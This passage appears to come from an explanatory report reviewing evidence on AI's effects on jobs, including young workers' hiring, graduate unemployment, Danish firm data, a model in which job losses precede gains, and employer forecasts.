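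The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. Their results differed for education, health care and government, where the survey showed exposed young workers doing much better than less exposed ones, while the payroll data showed them doing slightly worse. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers.

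The fall in hiring looks real in white-collar industries, but 19% probably overstates the fall for the whole country. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, also reports that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices once they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Young people may also be finding work at small new firms that ADP's records hardly cover.

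Unemployment figures show little sign of a crisis among recent graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026 because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer and they thought this might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

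This result is compatible with a large gap in exposed occupations. A graduate who fails to become a junior analyst and takes a warehouse job still counts as employed, but in a different group. The result is evidence against the claim that AI has put large numbers of graduates out of work, but it can't show whether they got the jobs they trained for.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, has looked for an effect of AI on workers of all ages. On 14 October 2026 it reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

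Evidence from Denmark is mixed. Esposito and Zhang report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no changes in earnings or working hours in official records, and that their estimates ruled out an effect larger than 2% two years after adoption. Bonin and colleagues found that employment at Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 was well below expected levels by late 2025. These findings could both be true if firms stopped hiring without changing the pay or hours of existing employees. The later study also allowed more time for an effect to appear.

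### Why losses could show up before gains

Esposito and Zhang looked for job losses and gains in 72 American industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that had existed before ChatGPT had a net loss of jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. Newly opened workplaces more than made up for this loss, and older workplaces had been shrinking at least as fast between 2019 and 2022.

If AI had caused the job losses, industries more exposed to language models should have lost more jobs. Industries with exposure one standard deviation above average lost 14.7% of their jobs, 1.1 points more than average, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. They also did not create noticeably more jobs at new workplaces. AI therefore had no detectable effect on job losses or job creation, although an effect of a few points is still possible.

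One explanation for why AI has created few jobs so far is that existing companies can use it to save labour before new ones are ready to hire. A company that answers customers' questions already has customers, so it can save labour as soon as AI gives good enough answers. Somebody who uses AI to start a business may have a working product within weeks but still has to test it, find buyers and win their trust before hiring anyone. Existing companies also need time to increase sales after AI lowers their costs.

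In their model, paid hours return to their old level once

hours for extra sales + hours to run new products + hours to develop products ≥ hours that AI saves.

Suppose a group of firms uses 1,000 hours of work a week, and AI saves 100 of them.

| | At once | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that AI saves | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Extra sales | 0 | +54 | +72 |
| Running new products | 0 | +10 | +20 |
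| Developing products | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Net change | −90 | −26 | +2 |

These numbers are invented to show the timing. Someone who measured the effect after three years would report a lasting loss, but the hours recover by the seventh year.

Nearly all the harm in the model comes from the delay. The 4.6% fall in paid hours after a sudden improvement in AI comes with an initial 9% fall in real wages, but hours fall by only 0.07% if existing firms can expand their sales immediately. A gradual improvement also does little harm, because sales and new products have time to keep up.

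The eventual recovery depends partly on an assumption about how much people choose to work as they get richer. With Esposito and Zhang's preferred values, hours worked are 0.3% higher after fifteen years. If people use more of their gains to work less, hours are still about 0.5% lower at that point, although people can buy more than before.

If AI had made firms much more efficient all at once, or over two years with sales slow to respond, the model implies that total hours would have fallen by at least 1%. A fall that large should have been visible in the payroll figures, but none has appeared. The remaining possibilities are a slow effect, in which losses and gains nearly cancel out, or no effect. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their industry figures would look the same in both cases.

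They argue that a slow effect would appear first in particular occupations and in the hiring of beginners, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it. That evidence favours a slow effect, but only somewhat, because there are rival explanations for weak youth hiring.

There are also early signs of gains. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which industries where AI can most help founders start a firm had 10% to 20% more new firms after ChatGPT's release. These studies count company registrations and start-ups, and the new firms tend to be small. If a founder can now do with AI what used to take three employees, more firms may not mean many more jobs.

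### What employers expect

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecast that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, or about 1.8 new jobs for each one lost. The forecast covers the effects of ageing populations, the switch to cleaner energy and changes in trade as well as technology, though people often quote it as a forecast about AI.

The forecast is based on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, who know their own plans but can't report on firms that don't exist yet. They also can't know whether their customers will spend the savings from automation in other industries, or whether their own growth will lead rivals to cut jobs. Such surveys largely leave out small firms and informal work, which account for much of the world's employment.

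Employers aren't especially good at predicting their own use of AI either. By late 2026, 25% of American workplaces were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports. That was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.
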